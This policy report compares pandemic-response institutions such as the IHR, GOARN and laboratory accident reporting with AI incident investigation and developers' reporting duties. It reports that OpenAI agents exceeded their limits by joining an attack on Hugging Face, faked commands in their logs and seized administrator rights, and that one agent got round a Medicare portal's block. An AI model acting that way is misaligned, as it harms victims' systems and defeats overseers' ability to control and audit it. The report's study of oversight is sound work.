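The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank with technical advice from WHO, is the main international source of grants for core capacities. It began work in 2022. According to WHO's February review, the Fund awarded more than $1.2 billion in its first three rounds, for 67 projects in 98 countries, and these grants helped attract another $11 billion. Some of the $11 billion might have been spent without the Fund, so it is a poor measure of what the grants achieved.

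WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness required about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. All three rounds together would cover about six weeks of that.

During the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, developing countries asked for a dedicated fund. They got Article 44 bis, which creates a Coordinating Financial Mechanism under the authority of the World Health Assembly. The Mechanism is supposed to identify gaps in funding, list available sources, help countries apply to them and encourage voluntary contributions. It has no guaranteed money, and the article doesn't oblige any state to contribute. It might help a ministry that struggles with the paperwork for the Pandemic Fund, but it wouldn't help one whose applications fail for lack of money.

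States also disagree about what the money should buy. Ramakrishnan argues that donors favour surveillance, which warns everybody, over the hospitals, medicines and staff that a country needs to respond. A country that finds a new virus and sends samples abroad protects the donor, but it may still have no vaccine for its own people. Finding a threat early can even leave a country worse off, as happened to South Africa with Omicron.

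WHO keeps a small, separate Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which pays for the first days of a response. According to Ramakrishnan's figures from WHO documents, WHO released $29.4 million from the fund for 24 emergencies in 2025, donors replaced only $10.6 million, and the fund held $17.6 million on 7 April 2026. Six weeks later, the first releases for the Ebola outbreak in Congo came to $3.9 million, more than a fifth of that balance.

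### How WHO sends a team

When a state needs people as well as money, WHO can call on the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which it set up in 2000. GOARN links several hundred public health agencies, laboratories, universities and charities. It borrows specialists from these partners and has no hospitals or large medical staff of its own.

A deployment normally starts when a health ministry asks WHO for help or accepts an offer. WHO staff and the ministry work out which skills are missing, such as running a field laboratory or tracing patients' contacts. WHO sends the partners a description of the work, they propose staff, and WHO selects a team with the ministry's agreement. The experts usually stay for several weeks.

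WHO generally pays for travel and living costs, and the experts' own employers keep paying their salaries. This makes missions cheap for WHO, but partners must be able to spare their staff, and few can during a pandemic, when every country wants the same specialists. WHO's own emergency workforce has also shrunk. Ramakrishnan reports that an independent oversight committee recorded a 23 per cent loss of staff, and that donors met only 58 per cent of WHO's emergency appeal in 2025.

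The national government stays in charge of the response. Visiting experts report to a WHO team leader, who works with the ministry, and they cannot close a market or order a local doctor to hand over records. GOARN has sent more than 3,000 experts abroad since 2000, including hundreds to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic. In 2023 WHO added a Global Health Emergency Corps, which helps countries assess their emergency workforce, sends extra staff and connects the officials who lead responses in different countries.

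A state can refuse a team or make it wait. In March 2003 a WHO team investigating SARS reached Beijing but needed more than a week to get permission to visit Guangdong, where the disease had begun. In January 2021 Tedros said publicly that he was disappointed that China had not finished the permissions for a team studying the origins of COVID-19, some of whose members had already set off. The team arrived in Wuhan days later, more than a year after the first known cases. WHO can warn other governments about a refusal, but samples can be lost while it waits for consent.

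### The first responders in Ituri

The 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo shows how quickly help can arrive once a government wants it. After the alert of 5 May, rapid response teams went to the two health zones concerned, Mongbwalu and Rwampara, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). WHO's *Democratic Republic of the Congo confirms new Ebola outbreak* reports that a WHO mission, including the head of its country office, was already in Ituri province when the laboratory confirmed the virus.

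WHO (2026) reports that within 72 hours of Congo declaring the outbreak, the agency had delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies from Kinshasa and from its emergency depots in Dakar and Nairobi, and more than 35 experts and first responders from WHO and the health ministry had deployed. Borrowing specialists from foreign institutions takes longer, so countries benefit from having staff and supplies nearby.

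The earlier investigation was slower, taking place eight days after the alert, whereas the 7-1-7 standard allows one day for an investigation to begin. Roads and security explain part of the delay. The US CDC described Ituri as having limited transport, difficult terrain and security problems that can complicate access for responders.

Other governments also sent help directly. The United States deployed a Disaster Assistance Response Team and started with $23 million in aid for the region, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. That was more than WHO's contingency fund had held in April. Such teams can be larger and better equipped than WHO's, but they answer to the government that sent them, which can choose to help one country and not another.

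### Who can investigate an AI incident

The three levels of Annex 1 have rough counterparts in AI. Engineers at a developer or a victim company notice unusual activity, as health workers notice unusual deaths. A national cyber agency can confirm an intrusion and link it to others. A testing institute can examine the model, as a national laboratory examines a virus.

Countries differ widely in their capacity to evaluate AI models. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, leaving out the United States and China, which have testing bodies of their own. They found an evaluation body in eleven: the EU, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia. They found none in Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. Most African and Latin American governments would therefore have to rely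 on a foreign institute, or on the developer, to learn why a model had harmed their citizens.

A country with an institute may still not hear about incidents. Schwab and colleagues searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for duties to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. They recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting and 78 "confirmed absences", cases where they looked for a rule and established that there was none. One jurisdiction can account for several absences. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own: France and Germany, which rely on EU law, and Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

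Schwab and colleagues argue that a working reporting duty needs a recipient, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law, and the third was a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Nineteen had no consequence. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding duty in force for the companies that provide the models.

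Some governments use older reporting channels for AI incidents. India requires organisations to report certain cyber incidents to its computer emergency team within six hours, and its guidance now lists AI-assisted attacks among them. South Korea has binding rules for AI developers, but its reporting duty is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. These channels have an advantage over a new agency because their staff already know the companies, but they receive only the reports their original rules cover. An AI system that deceives its operators may trigger no report if it doesn't expose personal data, interrupt a service or produce a suspicious payment.

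The same study found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies, so a pattern of small harms across several chatbots could go unnoticed. In public health, district and national officials do this job. They receive reports from many clinics and can notice when cases that look ordinary individually form an unusual cluster.

AI testing before release depends heavily on companies' own assessments. Of the 136 evaluation provisions in the study, 90 used self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent party, with some offering both. Six were in binding law. Most of the provisions specify a type of test but not what result would count as passing. Health ministries, by contrast, fill in a common form, and outsiders sometimes check the answers.

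The World Internet Conference found a similar pattern when it assessed 24 countries. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. It proposes sharing evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies with countries that have less capacity. This would help an institute that already has engineers, but a government without any would still need outside experts to come and help.

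### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work and its limits in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They agreed the terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and began that evening.

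The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers questioned this selection, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. After they pointed out remaining gaps, it invited them again on 15 and 16 August and supplied a much fuller set. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents had used. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

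The extra visits allowed the researchers to estimate, by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them, that they had more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records, which covered only what the intruders did on its systems.

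OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, however. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers were not allowed to examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's safeguards or its plans for repair. They also could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, a question METR had listed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents.

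The team also could not test the model mainly responsible. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous system, but it prevented the team from recreating the conditions of the attack to see what caused it. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and rely on staff to find it.

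Some of the evidence was damaged before the researchers arrived. OpenAI's switch to a fresh system on 6 July had wiped an earlier message board. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and none had exact times for each action. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked commands, so that the record showed one command while they ran another. All the fakes the researchers found were small experiments, but they could not rule out better fakes that they had missed. By the time OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, the agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it, but the researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way.

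Three people could not read all this in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The team used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

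OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except for a general description of the terms. It limited the researchers to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They took no payment beyond the credits.

The researchers also admit that a pressure GOARN's experts would recognise influenced some of their choices while drafting and editing. They depend on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness. One online critic was harsher, saying the company had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Both views can be right, because the public learned far more than it would have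 from OpenAI alone, but only about the questions the company chose.

### What a standing team would need

A permanent team could avoid several of METR's difficulties if governments settled the terms before an incident. The most useful change would be for the developer's home government to invite the team. A GOARN team works at the request of a health ministry, so a hospital that spread an infection cannot choose which wards the team inspects. Likewise, an AI company should not set the questions for an investigation of its own accident. The government would need legal power to admit the team to the company's premises, a power most testing institutes lack even for their own staff.

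Logs matter most in the first hours of an incident. A developer that suspects a serious incident should have to stop deleting records and copy them to storage that its agents cannot reach. The copies should include exact times, the instructions the agents received, and the messages they exchanged. The duty should also cover repairs to systems that agents have been using, such as the repair that erased the old message board at OpenAI. Storing these records costs money, because thousands of agents produce enormous amounts of them, and the rules would have to set how long companies must keep them.

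The team would also need access to the model. A developer could keep an encrypted copy that investigators may run only in a closed facility, with the agreement of both the company and the government. This is risky because the model may already have escaped once. A national testing institute with a secure laboratory might be a safer place for the copy than the developer's offices, but the copy would then become a target for thieves.

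Investigators will probably need AI to read the records, and they should not have to use the model they are investigating. A model from a rival developer would avoid that problem but might expose trade secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could work on the team's own computers. It would be weaker than the newest commercial models, so the team would need more people to check its work, or more time.

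Secrecy rules would have to protect customers' personal data, commercial secrets, and details that would help someone repeat the attack. The team could write a full report for governments, a technical warning for other developers with the same weakness, and a public account. If the company objected to a passage, an official outside both the company and the team could decide. METR and OpenAI negotiated such disputes between themselves, which worked partly because METR wanted to be invited again.

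GOARN's funding model could suit AI well, with universities and institutes continuing to pay their experts' salaries while an international fund covers travel and computing. Finding experts would be harder, because GOARN can choose among hundreds of institutions, but only a small number of people can investigate a frontier model. A government might also not accept experts from a rival state. A roster would need members from many countries who had already passed security checks, and a rule that nobody investigates a recent employer.

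A team could be useful even if the developer's government refused to admit it. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a hospital network in Kenya, the Kenyan government could invite investigators to examine the hospital's computers, preserve traces of the intrusion and help staff shut the agent out. They would learn less than METR did, because they would see only the hospital's side. But they would not need the company's permission, and Kenya would have its own evidence when it asked the American government for an explanation.

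## Laboratory accidents and developers' disclosure of their own incidents

METR's researchers could study the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI had admitted that its own agents were responsible. Like a laboratory whose staff catch the virus they are working on, a developer whose agents escape from a test holds the best evidence of what went wrong and has reason to fear the consequences of sharing it. The International Health Regulations (IHR) do not require laboratories to report. Some new AI laws do require developers to report, but they would not have covered most of what happened in 2026.

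### What the IHR require after an accident

When a laboratory loses control of a pathogen, its government must assess the event with the Annex 2 decision chart, as it would any outbreak. Article 7, as amended in 2024, requires the state to share all relevant public health information about an unusual event that might become a global emergency, whatever its origin, even if the virus came from one of the state's own institutes.

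Whether a state must report a laboratory infection to WHO depends on the pathogen. If a researcher catches SARS at work, the state must report even that single case. If a student catches Salmonella in a teaching laboratory, officials will probably answer no to all four questions in the chart and report nothing. A leak that has infected nobody may still count, because the IHR also cover events that could lead to disease. But officials would need two yes answers, which are hard to justify when there are no patients.

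Under Article 11, WHO should also give states information that might help them prevent similar incidents. That is the closest the IHR come to a system for learning from laboratory accidents, and it works only if WHO hears about them.

Governments often don't hear about laboratory accidents. The IHR don't require a laboratory to tell its own government about a spill or a torn glove. That is left to national law, which in most countries doesn't require it either, according to *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House.

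### How past accidents came to light

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The leak killed 68 people within six weeks, according to *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government kept to that story until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin said the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. The team reported in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

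SARS escaped from laboratories three times after the 2003 epidemic ended. In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore, who was working on West Nile virus, caught SARS from a contaminated sample. Hospital tests identified the disease in September. The government invited an international panel led by WHO to investigate, and the panel blamed poor laboratory standards. That December a military researcher near Taipei infected himself while cleaning up spilled waste. He travelled to a conference in Singapore before doctors diagnosed him. Neither man is known to have infected anyone else.

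The Beijing escape was worse. A student at the national virology institute fell ill on 25 March 2004 and travelled by train to her home province. She infected one of her nurses and her mother, who died. The health ministry reported a suspected case on 22 April, four weeks after the student fell ill, when doctors had begun to suspect that the nurse had SARS. Investigators later found that two other institute staff had caught the virus in February without anyone recognising it.

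Even the size of this well-studied outbreak is uncertain. WHO counted nine cases at the time. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) gives 11 cases and 747 exposures. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists four cases, perhaps because it leaves out people infected outside the institute.

In all three cities, hospitals treating patients raised the alarm, rather than a laboratory reporting a breach. Doctors in the region were also already looking for SARS. A milder infection can go unnoticed for much longer, as one did in Lanzhou, in north-western China. In July and August 2019, a factory there that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and Brucella bacteria escaped in its exhaust air. People usually catch brucellosis from livestock, and it can cause fever and joint pain for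 months. Nobody raised the alarm until November, when students at a nearby veterinary institute fell ill. City authorities announced the outbreak in December and reported 3,245 infections the following September. Blacksell and colleagues put the total at 10,528.

On a plain reading of Annex 2, the Lanzhou leak would have required notification because it was both serious and unusual, even though brucellosis rarely passes between people. Notifications do not automatically become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether China sent one.

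### Why the counts are too low

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, ProMED and two biosafety databases for accidents reported between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. Procedural errors, such as wearing the wrong protective equipment or mishandling samples, caused 69 per cent of the infections.

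The geography of these figures shows how incomplete they are. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and China for 11. It is far more likely that American laboratories publish more of their infections than that they cause three-quarters of the world's. A single Salmonella outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounts for 109 cases, so one missing report would have cut the world total by about a third. The researchers also searched only in English, Chinese and German.

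They say their data may be "the tip of the iceberg", since most reporting is voluntary and journals prefer dramatic cases. Doctors may also be unable to tell whether a technician with tuberculosis caught it at work or elsewhere. Ross and Harper report that many laboratories record accidents in a ledger that nobody sends to the national authorities, and that some workers keep quiet because they fear reprisals. Governments similarly fear appearing on a list of places where laboratory leaks start outbreaks.

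The count also depends on the method. Surveys up to 1976 found nearly 4,000 infections, partly because the researchers asked laboratory staff directly, so the fall to 309 may reflect the change of method as much as safer laboratories. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covers only three more years than the 2023 review but counts 712 infections. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that no existing list of such events is complete, partly because the lists rely on self-reporting.

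### What a legal duty adds

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires anyone licensed to work with dangerous microbes to tell the federal government without delay if a pathogen escapes or an incident may have made somebody ill. The Public Health Agency of Canada collects the reports through its Laboratory Incident Notification Canada system, and laboratories must follow up with the results of their own investigation.

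*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in published reports covering 21 years. The numbers are small, but the legal duty to report brought out three times as many cases in less than a third of the time. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience, so a regulator that watched only beginners would have missed them.

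The United States has a narrower scheme for a list of especially dangerous agents, such as anthrax. Laboratories must report a release whether or not anyone falls ill. From 2004 to 2010 they sent 639 such reports, of which 11 involved infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. None of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. Handling about 58 reports for every infection takes a lot of work, but it lets officials see where containment is failing before anyone dies.

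### AI agents that entered other people's systems

In 2026 at least three developers had agents or models that entered outside systems without permission, apart from the attack on Hugging Face.

| Developer | What its agents or models entered | Event | Discovery by the developer | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, and the prime minister announced it on 24 September, Australian time |
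| Anthropic | The systems of three organisations | Tests dating back to April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Google | Several companies' systems | During a test | Unclear | Google confirmed it after a press report |

Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, according to the news agency Anadolu. The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and public spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent requested information from Medicare's statistics portal. When the portal blocked the request, the agent found a way around the block and opened files that were not public.

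The harm was slight. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence the agent had reached patient records. The agent also visited three other Australian government websites, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared entirely normal.

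Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, and told Canberra 84 days after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He also ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

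The notification went to a general e-mail inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, BOL News reports. The agency later passed it to the national cyber security centre, which OpenAI could have contacted directly. A designated national contact point for AI incidents would have made that step unnecessary. It might not have removed every delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that e-mails and texts also show delays in Canberra.

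OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack much sooner, a day after tracing the attack to its agents. By then Hugging Face had published its own account and gone to the police, so the truth was likely to come out anyway. In the Australian case, only OpenAI knew what had happened. Two incidents cannot establish a motive, and the company was sorting through a large review at the time. But a developer can delay most easily when the victim has noticed nothing, as with the Lanzhou factory's neighbours, and a reporting law matters most in those cases.

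### The reporting duties that bind developers

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to report their own incidents, as Canadian law requires of laboratories. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European and American definitions of a reportable incident and find that most triggers depend on harm that has already happened.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
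|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | The same outcomes; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
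| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | The same events as in California | 72 hours |

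Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Meta is still legally required to report incidents without undue delay, but it has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

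New York's legislators first planned to tie reporting to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to Sidhu and colleagues. This is an improvement because that definition's clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. The clause does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it, presumably so that companies will keep running such tests.

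The Medicare incident would probably have triggered neither American law. Nobody was killed or injured, and the agent got around an Australian portal's controls rather than its developer's. If the portal had belonged to an EU government, the Code's clause on cybersecurity breaches might have applied, but only if the breach counted as serious, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in training. Australia had no binding reporting duty for model providers, as Schwab and colleagues found for every jurisdiction they studied outside the EU. OpenAI may therefore have taken weeks to tell Canberra without breaking any reporting rule.

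A reporting deadline would have helped only if it was short. OpenAI found the intrusion in August and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. That is longer than New York's 72 hours but not necessarily longer than California's 15 days. Both deadlines run only from when the company knows what happened, so the two months from June to August would not count.

The American laws also do not require anyone to pass the warning on. California's Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to tell the victim or a foreign state. Public health has the opposite gap, because a state must notify WHO but laboratories in most countries need not notify the state.

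Ortega, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit weaknesses in software. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, even if nobody had been harmed. The agency could then examine the model and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear plants, aviation and dangerous pathogens.

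The trigger would cover near misses, as the American rules on pathogen releases do. Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument, so a company that claimed little would have little to report. Ortega also limits the proposal to models released to the public, but notes that the same method could cover models a company uses internally. Without that extension, the proposal would have missed the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia, which happened during testing or training.

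### Punishing accidents or punishing silence

A duty to report is easier to enforce if reporting doesn't ruin the person who does it. Ross and Harper want governments to consider incentives for reporting, and warn that tighter rules achieve little if nobody enforces them. They also point out that senior managers often share the blame, for example by ignoring workers' concerns, although the worker who broke the procedure is the easiest to punish. After the Beijing escape, the director of China's disease control centre resigned. That was reasonable, since the institute had let SARS out more than once, but it also showed other directors that they could lose their jobs by admitting an accident.

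AI developers have learned a similar lesson. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, published a technical report and gave outside researchers access, and California still sued it. Companies will notice that the suit relies partly on events OpenAI had disclosed. The state can answer that OpenAI disclosed them after the damage was done, that the court may find negligence, and that no one would take safety rules seriously if a prompt admission excused everything.

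Aviation has found a workable compromise. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend pilots for unintentional violations they reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate body investigates crashes, and American law bars the use of its conclusions, but not the underlying facts, as evidence in claims for damages.

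AI regulators could copy most of this. An engineer who reports a near miss in good faith should keep their job and anonymity. A company that reports an incident promptly should face a smaller penalty, or none if it was a genuine accident, while a company that hides one should face a penalty heavy enough to deter concealment. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue might prefer to the embarrassment of a report. The European limit of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

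Protection for developers that disclose their own incidents should apply only to the regulator's penalties, because victims never agreed to the experiment. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have escaped a fine for the Medicare intrusion if it had told the Australian government within days of finding it in August. Waiting until September, as it did, would have brought a penalty for the delay, and the government could have billed it for the investigation either way.

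## The US withdrawal and the stalled Pandemic Agreement

In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving WHO, and in July it rejected the latest version of the International Health Regulations (IHR). Fines can push a company to report its accidents to a government, but nobody can fine a government for leaving an international health system. Since May 2025, WHO's other members have been unable to finish the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that would promise countries vaccines in return for samples of dangerous new viruses.

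### How a state can refuse or leave

Amendments to the IHR bind each state party unless it refuses them by a deadline. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gave most states ten months, until 19 July 2025, to refuse the 2024 amendments.

Four states (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) had longer to refuse, until 19 March 2026. They had rejected a small set of 2022 amendments that cut the period for refusing from 18 months to ten, so the old period still applied to them. The United States had itself proposed the shorter period.

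A state can also accept the rules with a reservation, a formal statement that limits how some provisions apply to it. When the United States accepted the 2005 text, it reserved the right to carry it out in keeping with American federalism, because the fifty states hold most public health powers. Other governments can object to a reservation, and the World Health Assembly can refuse it by majority vote if it defeats the purpose of the rules. Neither the governments nor the Assembly have such power over a rejection. A state that rejects an amendment stays under the older wording and can still accept the amendment later. Canada held off at first, and the 2024 amendments took effect there on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO.

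The rules for leaving WHO itself are less clear, because its constitution has no withdrawal clause, as CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) explains. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid in full what it owed for that fiscal year. The Soviet Union and several of its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, but WHO treated them as inactive members, and most came back later in the decade.

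A state that leaves WHO does not automatically leave the IHR. Phelan and Gostin (2025) treat withdrawal from each as a separate legal question in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*. Liechtenstein and the Holy See, for example, are parties to the IHR without being members of WHO. The United States must therefore still notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak, under the IHR text that predates the 2024 amendments.

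### How states agreed on the 2024 amendments

Governments agreed in 2022 to revise the IHR in response to COVID-19. Phelan and Gostin, health law scholars at American universities, report that sixteen states parties, some writing for whole regions, proposed more than 300 changes to 33 existing articles and six new ones. Gostin sat on the expert committee that had four months to review them. A working group of governments negotiated from November 2022 until after the 2024 Assembly had begun. The talks were close to collapse when the Assembly adopted the package on 1 June, its final day.

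States reached agreement partly by leaving out what each side wanted most. The United States did not get its faster procedure for outside reports, and developing countries did not get guaranteed money or medicines. States also kept the word "non-binding" in the definition of WHO's recommendations, which an early proposal would have deleted.

Phelan and Gostin list other gaps in the amendments, which do not deal with access to medical products outside emergencies or with the links between human, animal and environmental health. Nor do they clarify the rules on travel restrictions or require states to share samples and genome data, or the benefits of using them. Governments left the sharing rules to the Pandemic Agreement.

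The amendments added equity and solidarity to the principles of the IHR. Phelan and Gostin consider this a correction to rules under which poor countries had long been asked to warn rich ones and were offered little in return. They also argue that states accepted a broad view of what the Assembly may regulate under its opt-out power when they put finance and medical supplies into regulations. A government worried about WHO's reach could object to the amendments because of that broad view.

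The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The World Health Assembly resolution that adopted them, *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), schedules a review at the May 2027 Assembly of how the amended rules are working.

### Who rejected them, and why

The United States, Israel and Italy announced in July 2025 that they rejected the amendments. Austria lodged an objection to give its parliament time to consider them. In September 2025, WHO counted fourteen states not bound by the amendments. That count presumably included the four on the slower timetable, so probably no more than ten others had refused, some of them temporarily.

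Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the American decision. *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*, a Gold Report newsletter article sympathetic to the administration, summarises the reasons. Officials said the amendments gave WHO too much power over how countries respond to outbreaks, and that vague wording could lead to decisions based on political "solidarity" rather than on what works. They said WHO was still vulnerable to political pressure, especially from China. They warned of a return to COVID-19-era censorship, and of digital health documents that governments could use for surveillance. They also objected that an unelected body could press for lockdowns over "potential" risks, with little public input and no Senate review.

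Several of these points can be answered from the text of the IHR and from Phelan and Gostin's account, which they wrote before the rejection. The IHR still define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and Article 3 still affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The new committee on implementation must be "non-punitive". The word "potentially" has been in the definition of an international emergency since 2005, and the United States accepted that version without a Senate vote. On digital documents, Phelan and Gostin point out that governments already demanded proof of vaccination from travellers during the pandemic, and that the amendments clarify which documents governments may require.

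Other American complaints have more basis in the text. "Solidarity" is now a principle of the IHR, but it is unclear exactly what it requires of a government in an emergency. States must also develop the ability to counter misinformation, a requirement that a government could use as an excuse to silence critics. The complaint about political pressure fits what happened in Guinea in 2014, when WHO staff feared that a declaration would offend governments. But the country remains under the older text, which protects WHO no better against such pressure. States may also reject amendments individually, so the United States could have refused only those it disliked.

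### A withdrawal that WHO has not confirmed

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. The United States says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, then accused WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan at the end of 2019 about the pneumonia in Wuhan, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*.

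When the Assembly met in May 2026, WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal. The United States had given a year's notice but had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million, so it had apparently not met its own condition for leaving. Diplomats told CNA that most governments preferred to keep the question in a "grey zone". That is understandable, because accepting the withdrawal would make the dues harder to recover, while rejecting it would start a quarrel that WHO could not win. A later American government could also resume its seat more easily if the country had never formally left.

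Argentina announced its withdrawal soon after the United States did. Its legal case is weaker because, unlike the United States, it did not reserve a right to withdraw when it joined. WHO had not confirmed Argentina's withdrawal either.

The financial damage is clearer. WHO cut its 2026–2027 budget by about 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and other donors also gave less. According to 林, WHO merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, and an internal document obtained by Reuters showed a loss of 2,371 staff from the 9,401 employed at the start of 2025.

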